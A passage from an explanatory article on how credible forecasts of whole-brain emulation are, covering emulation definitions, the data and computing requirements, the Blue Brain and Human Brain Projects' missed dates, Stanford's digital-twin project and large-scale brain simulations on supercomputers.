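# How credible are timelines for whole-brain emulation and large-scale brain simulation?

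## What brain emulation means and what a date for it assumes

Whole-brain emulation means running a computer model that reproduces a brain's workings closely enough to behave as the original does. The original may be a typical brain of some species or the brain of one individual. Emulating a particular person's brain is popularly called "uploading". Neuroscientists would like to test theories and treatments on such models, and some people hope for a backup copy of themselves. Since the 2000s, research projects and forecasters have given dates for a human emulation ranging from "within 10 years" to the 22nd century.

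Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about neuroscience and computing, and some arises because people are dating different things under the same name.

### Neurons, synapses and the size of brains

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells, mostly on branches called dendrites, and passes signals on along a fibre called the axon. Most neurons in insects and mammals signal with spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long that a cell fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold. At a synapse, where an axon meets another cell, the spike usually triggers a release of chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses.

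Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, surveyed the five animals on which most of this research concentrates.

| Animal | Neurons | Volume of the brain |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a roundworm 1 mm long | 302 | 0.002 mm³ (whole animal) |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | 0.08 mm³ |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | 0.04 mm³ |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–460 mm³ |
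| Human | about 86 billion | 1–1.4 million mm³ |

The survey gives the worm a round 300 neurons; the usual count is 302. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a three-page summary of the same work, puts the increase in neurons at about 500-fold from worm to fly, another 500-fold from fly to mouse, and about 1,200-fold from mouse to human. The number of synapses grows even faster. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the survey's website (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists about 6,200 synapses for the worm and 50 million for the fly, which works out to roughly 20 per neuron in the worm and 360 in the fly. The human cortex has about 10,000 per neuron.

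The worm is also unusual in that only a few of its neurons appear to spike. Many of the others seem to signal with graded voltages, so success with this smallest nervous system would not necessarily carry over to larger ones.

### Simulation and emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that followed a workshop in Oxford in May 2007, borrowed the word "emulation" from computer science, where it means getting one machine to run as another by copying its low-level operations. Their formal version goes as follows. Suppose a system has an internal state $x(t)$ at time $t$. A rule $f$ turns the present state and the inputs $I$ into the next state, and a rule $g$ turns the state into outward behaviour $O$:

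$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model has a state $X$ and rules $F$ and $G$. The model *simulates* the system if, given the same inputs and a matching starting state, its output stays within some tolerance of the original's. It *emulates* the system if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$ when each state of the model is paired with exactly one state of the original. For example, a table of answers to every sum a pocket calculator can do would simulate the calculator, while a program that copied its logic circuits step by step would emulate it.

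Under a strict reading of the definition, no brain could be emulated. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial error grows until the model and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore chose a weaker standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the noise already in the brain. An emulation of a person would not have to predict that person's next sentence, as long as it did something the person might have done.

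Zanichelli and colleagues, who adopt these definitions, illustrate them with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's style and with the diarist's opinions, and on questions the diary covers, it could be impossible to tell apart from an emulation. But if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

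In this usage, large language models already count as brain simulations of a sort, as survey leader Max Schons told the Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation, in May 2026. A forecast of "simulation" is therefore very easy to meet.

The roadmap distinguishes three grades of emulation. A *brain emulation* models the states and dynamics of a brain in fairly fine detail. A *mind emulation* is a brain emulation accurate enough to produce the experiences of a mind, and a *person emulation* is a mind emulation of one particular mind. The roadmap is not quite consistent about the last term, because its list of success criteria also uses it for a model that can fill a social role, such as a job, which a model might do without experiencing anything.

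### How much detail to copy

An emulation copies a brain's internal workings at some chosen level of detail, and the choice is wide. The cheap end is the point neuron, a model cell with no shape. The usual kind, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, needs one equation for its voltage $u$:

$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Incoming current $I$, acting through a resistance $R$, raises or lowers the voltage $u$, which leaks back towards its resting value at a speed that $\tau$ sets. When $u$ reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike and resets. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron for each millisecond of brain time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, based on measurements of the squid's giant axon, adds equations for the membrane's sodium and potassium channels and requires from a few hundred to well over a thousand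 operations.

A biophysically detailed neuron joins several such compartments into a branching tree, so that signals on one dendrite can interact before they reach the cell body. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes, though some models have thousands. At the most detailed end of the range, molecular dynamics follows individual atoms. A run typically simulates picoseconds to nanoseconds, or a few microseconds on high-performance hardware, while ion channels often take milliseconds or longer to open and close. Purpose-built supercomputers have brought progress, but Zanichelli and colleagues still think modeling even one neuron this way for a useful length of time is unrealistic. They expect the method mainly to supply numbers for coarser models.

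The roadmap sorts the options into eleven levels, from blocks of conventional AI software at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Level 4 consists of spiking networks of point neurons. Level 5 adds ion channels and branched cells, and level 6 adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, participants generally favoured levels 4 to 6, though two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9, which track the states and positions of protein complexes, might be necessary at first.

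Two forecasters who agree on everything about computers could still give dates six decades apart if one of them thinks simpler neuron models are enough. The roadmap's estimates of the computing power needed to emulate a human brain range from $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak hardware speed has grown about threefold every two years. At that rate, a $10^{15}$-fold increase takes about 63 years.

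Anyone who stops at level 4 or 5 assumes *scale separation*, which means that a modeller can ignore or summarise the physics below some level of detail without changing the behaviour above it. Lasers and computers have this property. Physicists can predict how a laser beam's modes grow and decay without following each atom, and one can copy a computer's logic without modelling the currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids lack it, so nobody can predict their large-scale motion without computing the small-scale motion too. In a brain, the cut-off might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for the strength of the connection could replace its chemistry, or it might lie lower, where a model could use concentrations instead of single molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom left open whether brains have a usable cut-off, and accepted that whole-brain emulation is infeasible without one.

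If the cut-off exists, it supports the boldest claim in the roadmap, that people could copy a brain without understanding it as a whole. They would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. For example, if synchronised oscillations help the brain bind separate features into one concept, a correct model of the neurons would oscillate too, whether or not its builders knew what the oscillations were for. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that builders would still need enough theory to know which data matter, and enough knowledge of high-level behaviour to test the result. They also noted a trade-off between theory and computing. A coarse model needs less computing but requires its builders to know what whole brain regions compute, while a fine one relies on simpler science but needs enormous amounts of data and processing.

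Emulation also assumes that a computer can calculate brain activity, or at least every part of it that affects behaviour. Scientists must understand the components at the chosen level well enough to model them, and a practical machine must be able to run the model. Accurate behaviour must depend only on the brain and some parts of the body. Strong metaphysical assumptions are necessary only for the claim that the model has experiences, which requires that different physical systems can have the same mental states. The roadmap presents these assumptions as a first draft and adopts a rule from the computer scientist Nick Szabo that designers of an untested technology should list their untested assumptions, along with experiments that would reduce the uncertainty.

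### The chain behind every date

A working emulation needs five things, and a date for the whole depends on all of them.

To scan a brain's structure, technicians usually preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each section with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron through the stack, and people correct its errors. The thinnest axons measure about 50 nanometres or less, and the Oxford workshop concluded that a scan would have to resolve 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.

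*Inferring function.* The images show the shapes of cells and the contacts between them, but little about which transmitter a synapse uses, which receptors face it or which ion channels a membrane contains. These determine how strongly and how quickly a cell responds. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes the state of the brain's network by features such as ion concentrations, receptor densities and patterns of phosphorylation (chemical tags that alter what proteins do), none of which a bare wiring diagram contains. Modellers therefore need a structure-to-function mapping, a rule for inferring how neurons and synapses behave from their anatomy and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues consider this problem unsolved and, for mammals, unavoidable, because they foresee no instrument that could record all the neurons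 of a living mouse brain at once. The Carboncopies foundation, which calls it the "functionalization problem", adds that the data needed depend on the emulation's purpose.

A computer running a brain emulation has to hold the state of every neuron and synapse in memory and move signals between processors fast enough. For mammal-sized brains, memory and the links between chips now limit modellers more than arithmetic speed does.

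An emulated brain needs some kind of body, because a brain with no input or output can't produce behavior. Some researchers think a generic virtual body would suffice, since people remain themselves after losing limbs or receiving cochlear implants. Others reply that a person's motor skills are tuned to their own limbs, and their moods to their own hormones, so a faithful emulation might also need a copy of the original body.

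Validation means testing a model against measurements its builders did not use. Sandberg and Bostrom wanted such tests at every stage, so that a bad scan would not go unnoticed and corrupt the later stages. One test they proposed for a finished emulation is to train an animal, scan its brain, and check whether the emulation has kept the trained response.

Suppose a forecaster gives these chances, invented for illustration, that each link will be ready for a human brain by 2045.

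| Link | Chance by 2045 |
|---|---|
| Scanning | 90% |
| Inferring function | 30% |
| Running | 95% |
| Body | 90% |
| Checking | 80% |

A newspaper could accurately quote this forecaster as 95% confident that a computer able to run a human brain will exist by 2045, but the computer is only one of five links. If the links succeed or fail independently, the chance that all five are ready is 0.90 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or about 18%. That figure may be too low, since progress on one link can help another. For example, scans that show molecules would also help with inferring function. Even so, the chance that all five are ready cannot exceed that of the least likely link, which is 30%. If five independent links each had a 50% chance of being ready by a given date, the chance that all five were ready would be 1 in 32.

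The links also differ in how predictable they are. Computing has a long, regular record of improvement because huge markets fund it, while microscopy and image processing depend mostly on research funding. According to the roadmap, estimating the properties of cells and synapses from scans has weak drivers and few researchers, which makes it one of the hardest parts to predict. More funding would not remove these differences, because it buys microscopes and processors far more readily than neuroscientific insight. Computing therefore offers forecasters a smooth trend to extrapolate, but it is also the link whose outcome is least in doubt. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* identifies experimental data as the main barrier at present, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

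Sandberg and Bostrom's method of dating has a related limit. They proposed to use the requirements of each level of detail and the trends in scanning and computing to calculate the earliest time at which enough resources would exist to build an emulation at a given price. The result is only a lower bound on the date, because the resources could exist for decades before anyone knew how to use them.

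### One phrase, several events

The 2025 survey tried to fix a lower limit for the word "emulation". On its website, Zanichelli and colleagues require a *minimal brain emulation* to meet five conditions:

- it covers approximately all the neurons;
- an accurate connectome, down to the synapse, constrains it;
- it includes different types of cell;
- its neurons are point neurons or something more detailed;
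- it runs at the timescale of spikes.

A model that meets all five criteria is only a candidate emulation, because how faithfully it matches a real brain has to be measured separately. The criteria also leave out learning, a body, and neuromodulation, in which chemicals such as dopamine change how neurons and synapses respond.

The survey defines "approximately all" in two ways. The full report counts a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons, while the website requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) describes a 2024 model of the fruit fly with a little over 127,000 neurons. If the fly's brain has 140,000 neurons, the model includes 91% of them, which meets the first threshold but not the second. If it has 130,000, the lower count that the survey also cites, the model includes 98%. Adding the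 nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, raises the total to about 166,000 neurons, of which the model covers 77%.

Counting neurons can also mislead because the human brain's neurons are unevenly distributed. About 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. A model of the cortex alone would include less than a fifth of the brain's neurons. A model of the cortex and cerebellum without the brainstem or thalamus would include about 99% and satisfy the 90% rule, though no person could live with such a brain. The website's condition on volume should rule out that model.

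Schons's guide requires much more of what it calls a biologically faithful emulation, which must include branched neurons, connections that grow and wither, interacting systems of neuromodulation, non-neural cells and a virtual body. Schons therefore uses two definitions, published within weeks of each other, and a fly model could meet the less demanding one years before the other. In May 2026 the Allen Institute reported that scientists expect full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish in three to eight years, but it did not say which definition the estimate used.

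The range is wider for humans. Sandberg and Bostrom's success criteria alone include nine events that a journalist might call a human brain in a computer.

| Success criterion | What has to exist |
|---|---|
| Parts list | An inventory of the brain's components at one size scale, with their properties and interactions |
| Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D image of a whole brain |
| Brain database | Scan and parts list joined, with one model object for each object in the brain |
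| Functional emulation | A running model with basic brain-like activity, such as slow-wave sleep or waking |
| Species-generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, but nobody in particular |
| Individual emulation | Activity closer to one person's brain than to any other, with most memories and skills |
| Social role-fit emulation | A model that can fill a human role, for example by doing every task in a job |
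| Mind emulation | Experiences of the same kind as the original's |
| Personal identity emulation | A model that is a continuation of the original person |

The roadmap's analysis stops at individual emulation because it considers the social and philosophical criteria too poorly understood to work with. Someone who predicts a functional emulation by 2050 and someone who predicts an individual emulation by 2090 may hold the same beliefs about neuroscience.

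One event outside the table has already happened. Schons reports that researchers have run a simplified model of roughly human size on about 14,000 graphics processors, at 120 times slower than real time. The model was not based on a human wiring diagram, because the largest piece of human brain imaged at synaptic resolution measures about one cubic millimetre. If such a model counts as "a human brain simulation", the date for one has passed. This does not conflict with the Allen Institute's estimate that the human brain is a few decades away, because that estimate is about emulation.

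## Dated promises by brain-simulation projects and how they turned out

In 2009 Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss technical university EPFL, told a TED conference that he would build a digital version of the human brain within 10 years. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) reports that he also said that, if the work succeeded, he would send a hologram of the emulated brain to the TED audience a decade later. He had not sent the hologram by 2019.

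Markram was speaking as head of the Blue Brain Project, which ran from 2005 to the end of 2024 with Swiss government funding. He also co-founded the Human Brain Project, a European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023. Neither project emulated a human brain. How much this should count against later predictions depends on why they failed to do so, and therefore on what Markram based his date on.

### The argument for ten years

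Markram thought neuroscientists could build a brain without first understanding it. According to Frégnac's critical history of both projects, *How Blue is the Sky?* (2021), he held that past animal experiments supplied enough knowledge to start and that the simulations would then generate more. As far as one can reconstruct it from later explanations, his argument had four steps.

1. The cortex consists largely of small columns with a similar layout, so a team that can build one column of rat cortex has a unit it can repeat. In Mackenzie's *The Markram Interviews Part Three*, an interview from 2020, Markram called this circuit the "CPU" of the neocortex.
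2. Nobody has to measure every connection. Markram holds that most connections are "statistical accidents", which arise where the branches of two neurons happen to meet. An algorithm that knows the shapes and positions of the cells can therefore predict the wiring.
3. Building any mammal's brain is the same process, so a method that works for rats and mice will carry over to people.
4. Supercomputers will grow large enough in time. Blue Brain began on one of IBM's Blue Gene machines.

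Only the claim about supercomputers was supported by a long trend, and the trend was too slow. A brain of 86 billion neurons is 2.8 million times the size of a column of about 31,000. If peak speed triples every two years, the rate Zanichelli and colleagues give, increasing it by that factor takes 27 years. A project can get there sooner by buying a bigger machine, but in 2020 Markram still wanted a computer 1,000 times more powerful than Blue Brain's, which would take another 13 years of growth at the same rate.

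The claim about columns has a different problem, because repeating even a perfect column would produce only a cortex, which has less than a fifth of the brain's neurons.

### How the team built a piece of rat cortex

Six years after the talk, *Reconstruction and Simulation of Neocortical Microcircuitry* (Markram, Muller and colleagues, 2015) presented a first draft of the repeatable unit. It models a block of about 0.29 mm³ from the somatosensory cortex, which handles touch, of a two-week-old rat, and contains about 31,000 biophysically detailed neurons. Two later papers reuse the model and describe how it was built. *Data-Driven Modeling of Cholinergic Modulation of Neural Microcircuits* covers the cells, and *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* covers the wiring.

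1. Researchers measured the thickness of the cortex's layers, and software drew a six-sided prism about 2 mm deep to hold the cells.
2. They measured the density of neurons in each layer and the share of each cell type. An algorithm used these figures to choose a position for every cell.
3. In slices of rat brain 0.3 mm thick, they recorded from single neurons, stained them and traced their branches in three dimensions. Slicing cuts branches off, so software regrew the missing ends, corrected for shrinkage and copied the cells until it had enough of all 55 shape types.
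4. Software found the places where one cell's axon touched another cell's dendrite. It kept only as many as would match measured numbers of synapses per connection and measured densities of boutons, the swellings on an axon where synapses form. This left about 8 million connections with 37 million synapses.
5. An optimisation routine adjusted the density of ion channels in each model membrane until the cell responded to injected current as recorded cells had. Combining the shapes with the electrical types gave 207 kinds of neuron.
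6. Recordings from pairs of connected cells gave the strength and timing of some kinds of synapse. The team generalised from these to the kinds nobody had recorded.
7. A probabilistic rule assigned synapses to the fibres arriving from the thalamus, which relays touch signals to the cortex. The rule used bouton densities from the area that serves the whiskers.

None of the model's 8 million connections was copied from an observed one. According to *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations*, the cells' shapes came from real neurons, but algorithms constrained by sparse data set each cell's placement, connectivity and electrical properties. The model represents a typical piece of young rat cortex rather than the cortex of a particular rat.

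Markram and colleagues report that the simulations reproduced a range of experiments, in slices and in living animals, "without parameter tuning". Once they had fixed the cells and synapses, they did not adjust them to get the right behavior from the whole network. This is a strength because a model with millions of adjustable numbers can fit almost anything. The network also switched sharply between synchronous activity, in which many cells fire together, and asynchronous activity, depending on conditions such as the concentration of ions around the cells.

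It is less clear how much the anatomical detail contributed. Frégnac draws on a 2015 commentary by Christof Koch and Michael Buice, who found that some of the numbers that set the network's excitability came from simple empirical models of transmitter release. The detailed circuit was probably irrelevant to some of the main predictions. Frégnac adds that sparse firing and travelling waves also appear in large models with much less biological realism, so finding them in this model is little evidence that its details are right. Even matching spikes is weak evidence, because different mixtures of excitation and inhibition can produce the same spikes.

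The block was also simulated without the rest of the brain. *Cortical cell assemblies and their underlying connectivity*, which uses an updated version of the model, reports that the neurons still lacked most of their synapses because these come from regions outside the model. The team injected random noise into every cell body to make up for the missing input.

### A model 140 times larger

Blue Brain's next cortex model had 4.2 million neurons and 13.2 billion synapses, and covered eight areas of the rat's somatosensory cortex. It had about 6% as many neurons as a mouse brain and one twenty-thousandth as many as a human brain. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, which describes the model's physiology, lists three extrapolations the team made: using mouse data for rats, adult data for juveniles, and data from the hind-limb and whisker areas for all eight areas.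 The repeating unit was still an assumption, because no data existed on how the mix of electrical types differs between areas.

The same paper shows how few measurements of synapses exist. The model's 60 shape types form 3,600 ordered pairs, although many of these rarely or never connect. The team could compare connection strength with laboratory values for 27 pairs. The correlation was 0.99, but the team had already fitted the synapses to measured strengths, so the match mostly shows that the fitting worked. It is more impressive that only 10 free parameters remained for the behaviour of the whole network, all describing input from the missing regions.

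In the assessment eLife published with the paper, the reviewers found the results solid but thought they "could have likely been obtained using a much smaller portion of the model". Mineault quotes this verdict as a fair summary of what the Human Brain Project achieved, although the model was Blue Brain's. He leaves out the next sentence, in which the editors call the release of the platform a significant contribution.

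One reviewer pointed out that only one figure in the paper dealt with simulations of all eight areas, while most used one or a few small columns, and called this "relatively incremental progress" over 2015. The model was never given a task or a realistic touch to respond to. Most of the recordings used for comparison came from whisker experiments, though the model leaves out the whisker area. At some settings the network fired in synchronised bursts that resembled epilepsy.

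The modellers replied that they had not known whether such a large network would be stable, and that they first had to get it right at the scale of a column. They said they mainly wanted to give other groups a well-described model to build on. After the revisions, the reviewer thought most of the limitations remained, but that the paper now described them better and was a step forward for the field.

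The remark about a smaller portion matters most for the timeline because Blue Brain expected to get from a column to a brain by adding columns, and the first 140-fold increase had yielded few results that needed the extra size.

### The Human Brain Project

In 2013 the European Commission launched the Human Brain Project as one of its first two "flagships", ten-year programmes for which each candidate could request up to a billion euros. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), an expert panel's report, quotes the original proposal's aim to build a computing infrastructure for worldwide research on the brain "and ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". One of the project's platforms would combine data into models at several levels, starting with the mouse and working up to the human. Comparing the simulations with experiments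 would reveal which data were missing, and filling those gaps would improve the models.

The case for doing this now rested on computing. Markram wrote that modern information technology had, for the first time, brought an understanding of the human brain "within sight". Frégnac recalls that the flagships' promoters compared them with the race to the moon, the Human Genome Project and the European particle physics laboratory CERN. He finds all three comparisons weak. The moon programme had an obvious test of success, the safe return of the astronauts. The genome project relied on technology that was already clearly feasible. At CERN, theorists help to design the instruments so that the data will test explicit predictions, whereas the brain projects collected data first in the hope that theory would follow.

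Every flagship was offered the same ten years and billion euros, so the schedule came at least as much from the funding scheme as from any estimate of the work. Markram later defended ambitious timelines, arguing that they force people to examine what a goal would take. That may be a good reason to set a date, but others should not read a date set for planning as a forecast.

In July 2014, early in the project, several hundred scientists signed an open letter asking the Commission to review the project's governance and scientific approach and set up an independent steering committee. A mediation committee of 27 members began work that autumn and reported in March 2015. It recommended fewer activities, a return of cognitive neuroscience to the programme, and "concrete and achievable" objectives that the project could reach in the time available. According to Pipa and colleagues, the consortium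 accepted the recommendations in full and changed its structure and scientific scope. Markram lost the leadership in 2015.

People who followed the project closely still describe its purpose differently. Frégnac writes of ten years of work "to produce the promised digital simulation of the human brain". *A postmortem of the Human Brain Project* (Mahfoud, 2026), a sociologist's account based partly on six months in Markram's laboratory, describes an attempt to build the first large-scale digital infrastructure for brain research. The proposal supports both descriptions, since it promised an infrastructure by the end of the grant and "ultimately" an emulation.

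Pipa and colleagues judge the project a success by the narrower aim. It received €607 million from the EU and involved more than 500 researchers at 155 institutions. It produced EBRAINS, an online research infrastructure with over 1,000 datasets and 250 models, a detailed atlas of the human brain, and two working systems of brain-inspired chips. The project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets.

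The panel considers brain simulation probably one of the project's most successful parts, but its best example, The Virtual Brain, works very differently from Markram's method. This simulation engine, whose development began before 2015, represents whole populations of neurons with a few equations instead of modelling each cell. Doctors can fit it to one patient's scans to estimate where seizures start. In 2024 a French trial at 13 hospitals, with a planned 356 patients, was testing whether this helps epilepsy surgeons. The panel calls such personalised models an "unforeseen" advance. It is more reserved about the original ambition, saying that work connecting the brain's microscopic level to behaviour is "still in its early phase" and that large-scale simulation at the level of cells needs more computing than most researchers can get.

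The panel was independent, but the Commission had funded the project and commissioned the assessment. Frégnac had predicted something like this three years earlier, writing that a megaproject is "doomed to succeed" once funders have invested too much to withdraw. Frégnac is not neutral either, since he co-wrote a critical article on the project in *Nature* in 2014.

### "Have you failed?"

In 2020 Mackenzie asked Markram whether the TED promise had failed. "We have not yet completed building a complete digital brain," Markram answered, but he said the project had passed most of the key milestones. He blamed the delay on neuroscientists sharing data less freely than expected, the lack of a global standard for labelling and storing data, and the absence of the collective excitement he had hoped for. He also said that the TED remarks were "vision statements" and that the media had turned them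 into something different from the scientific goals in the grants.

The last point is partly fair. The grants did list smaller milestones, and Blue Brain met many of them. By 2007 it could automatically reproduce the electrical behaviour of a recorded neuron. In 2018 it released an atlas of the cells in the whole mouse brain, and in 2019 it published rules for connecting about 10 million neurons of the mouse cortex through 88 billion synapses. But the ten-year date came from Markram himself, not from journalists' exaggeration. The explanation about data is more informative, because it means the schedule depended on measurements that the project could not make itself or force other laboratories to produce and share.

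Markram then gave a new date, a first draft of the whole mouse brain "by 2024-2028", and said that the human brain was not yet on Blue Brain's roadmap. When the Blue Brain Project closed at the end of 2024, it announced that its mission "was completed after developing all the main algorithms" needed to build faithful digital copies of the brain. Its list of algorithms includes one for simulating the whole mouse brain. But Blue Brain Project's *Timeline and Achievements* lists no completed model of a whole mouse brain in its entries for 2020 to 2024. The collection that the project previewed in October 2024 contains "several very detailed models of brain regions".

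Frégnac traces this drift in both projects from the original aim of a digital brain that might shed light on the mind to databases and atlases that let researchers zoom in and out. Markram was already lowering expectations in 2011, when he told *Science* that the result would be "far more boring" than the public hoped, a machine that scientists would book for half a day to test a hypothesis.

| Year | Goal or date |
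|---|---|
| 2009 | A digital human brain in 10 years |
| 2011 | "A facility to build brain models" |
| 2013 | An infrastructure, and "ultimately" an emulation of the brain's capabilities |
| 2020 | A first draft of the mouse brain by 2024–2028, with no date for the human brain |
| 2021 | An official end-point of 2050 for Blue Brain, as Frégnac reports |
| 2024 | Mission completed, with the main algorithms developed |

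Other scientists use Blue Brain's tools. The project published about 300 papers and 18 million lines of code, and a foundation has offered its virtual laboratories to outside researchers since 2025. None of this fulfils the promise of 2009. The tools may have shortened the remaining work, but counting them as partial progress towards the promised date would require showing that they did. Markram's claim that the road ahead was now clear is hard to test, because the project never set a measurement for distinguishing a faithful copy of a brain from an unfaithful one.

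### What a missed date can show

The two projects hardly count as two failures, since Blue Brain conceived the Human Brain Project and both began under the same leader with much the same method. Even two independent failures would be thin evidence. Suppose someone starts with no opinion about how often such promises come true and treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After $s$ successes in $n$ attempts, Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next one succeeds:

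$$P = \frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

One failure lowers the estimated chance of success from 1/2 to 1/3, and a second lowers it to 1/4. A starting estimate of 1/2 is too high for a feat this hard, but the calculation shows that one or two failures are weak evidence.

The reasons for the Human Brain Project's failure are more informative than the number of missed promises. Mineault argues that many of the tools for measuring the details inside cells did not exist and that the project never intended to make the measurements itself. Any later forecast that relies on data nobody is collecting has the same weakness. A plan to collect the data would remove that weakness, though the forecast may have others.

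Frégnac blames the over-promising on competition for very large grants, another cause that could recur. He says a ten-year horizon is short enough to persuade funders that they will live to see the result and long enough to allow hope of a technical breakthrough. If the goal proves too hard, the leaders can say that ten years was too short. Dates issued while someone is raising money are therefore less credible, including those from companies such as Eon Systems, which has promised an emulation of a mouse.

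Some large neuroscience projects have delivered what they announced. Mineault contrasts the Human Brain Project with the Allen Institute, whose planners described a series of atlases in a 2014 book, *The Future of the Brain*, and then produced them. Mineault attributes this to a detailed roadmap backed by a budget and an organisation. The type of goal probably mattered as much, because an atlas requires many measurements, while Markram's simulated brain also required rules of biology that nobody had yet discovered. His missed date is weak evidence about whether emulation is possible, or about projects that start from a real connectome instead of a statistical one.

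### Stanford's digital twin

On 2 November 2026 Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute launched a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of imaging data from roughly 100 people over five years. The investor Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project. Stanford has not disclosed the amount.

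The team will use two kinds of scanner. Functional magnetic resonance imaging with a 7-tesla magnet tracks blood oxygen to within about a millimetre but is slow. A helmet of magnetic sensors tracks brain activity by the millisecond but is poor at locating it. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten experimental campaigns, each adding a domain of mental function. In the first, participants watch and listen to natural scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced, in one scanner and then in the other.

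The word "twin" suggests more likeness than the method provides. Blue Brain fixed the properties of cells and synapses and then observed the resulting activity. The Stanford team will train an artificial neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the recorded activity. Those numbers need not correspond to anything in a brain. By the definitions in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, this would be a simulation rather than an emulation.

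One of the models behind the idea is a digital twin of the mouse visual cortex by the Stanford researcher Andreas Tolias. His laboratory trained it on the activity of neurons in mice watching action films such as *Mad Max*, according to Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Building AI simulations of the human brain*. The human project has no such recordings of single neurons. A cubic millimetre of human brain contains 60,000 to 86,000 neurons on average, and a scanner with millimetre resolution measures their combined effect on blood flow.

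The team hopes to get round this with its "super-resolution" hypothesis, which holds that a model that has to match both kinds of scan and the participants' behaviour will reproduce brain activity in finer detail than either scanner can record, rivalling electrodes inside the brain. The hypothesis could be wrong even if the model predicts scans very well, because many different patterns of firing would produce the same scan. The direct test would be to compare the model's finer predictions with recordings from electrodes implanted in patients for medical reasons.

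The project team does plan to check the model against conditions it was not trained on, other groups' data and simpler models. The comparison with simpler models would show early on whether the extra complexity is justified, which eLife's reviewers doubted in the case of Blue Brain's large cortex model. Success would also have practical uses. In *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain* (Chan, 2026), the Stanford scientist Daniel Yamins gives the example of working out where to intervene to move a brain from a diseased state to a healthy one.

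The Transmitter reports open questions about whether the project is scientifically useful and feasible. Its article *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) describes a wider argument over whether models that predict brain responses help explain how brains work. In mid-November 2026 the team was waiting for ethics approval to recruit participants. Its five-year target applies to the data, so by late 2031 anyone will be able to check whether the 14,000 hours of data exist. The institute has set no date for a finished model, and even a model that predicted every scan correctly would not show when anyone could emulate a human brain.

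## Simulations that match a brain's size on supercomputers

In October 2005, the year Blue Brain began, the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich finished running a model with about 100 billion neurons, slightly more than a human brain has. He used 27 ordinary processors, which took 50 days to simulate one second. The model had almost a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) synapses, far too many to store, so the program regenerated them whenever it needed them. Izhikevich wrote that one second of simulation was no significant contribution to neuroscience, though he had learned from it what a model of that size requires.

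Other teams have since matched the human brain's neuron count on much larger machines. These runs don't show that emulation is near, any more than the 2005 simulation did, because the programmer chooses the number of neurons. Given a rule for connecting cells at random, a program can create as many as the machine can handle.

### IBM's cat

In November 2009 a team at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which reviews earlier runs, reports that the simulation had 1.617 billion neurons and ran on 147,456 processors with 144 terabytes of memory. When each neuron fired once a second on average, it ran 643 times slower than real time, and the slowdown grew in proportion to the firing rate.

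Markram, who had promised a human brain within 10 years that same summer, wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer and sent copies to journalists. He called the announcement a hoax. He argued that IBM's simulated cells were mere points without branches or ion channels, and that a large network of them did not come close to an ant's brain, let alone a cat's.

Markram had a rival method to defend, but he was right to object to the cat label. IBM's network used average connection patterns from the visual cortex of cats, not the wiring of any individual cat. With 1.6 billion neurons, it could almost as easily have been called a tenth of a human cortex. His other objection, that a brain model needs to include neurons' branches and ion channels, is harder to judge because nobody has established how much detail is enough.

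### The Fudan model and its one real brain

A team at Fudan University in Shanghai went further than IBM by basing its model on scans of a particular person's brain. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024) describes a network of 86 billion neurons, and the person scanned was the paper's corresponding author.

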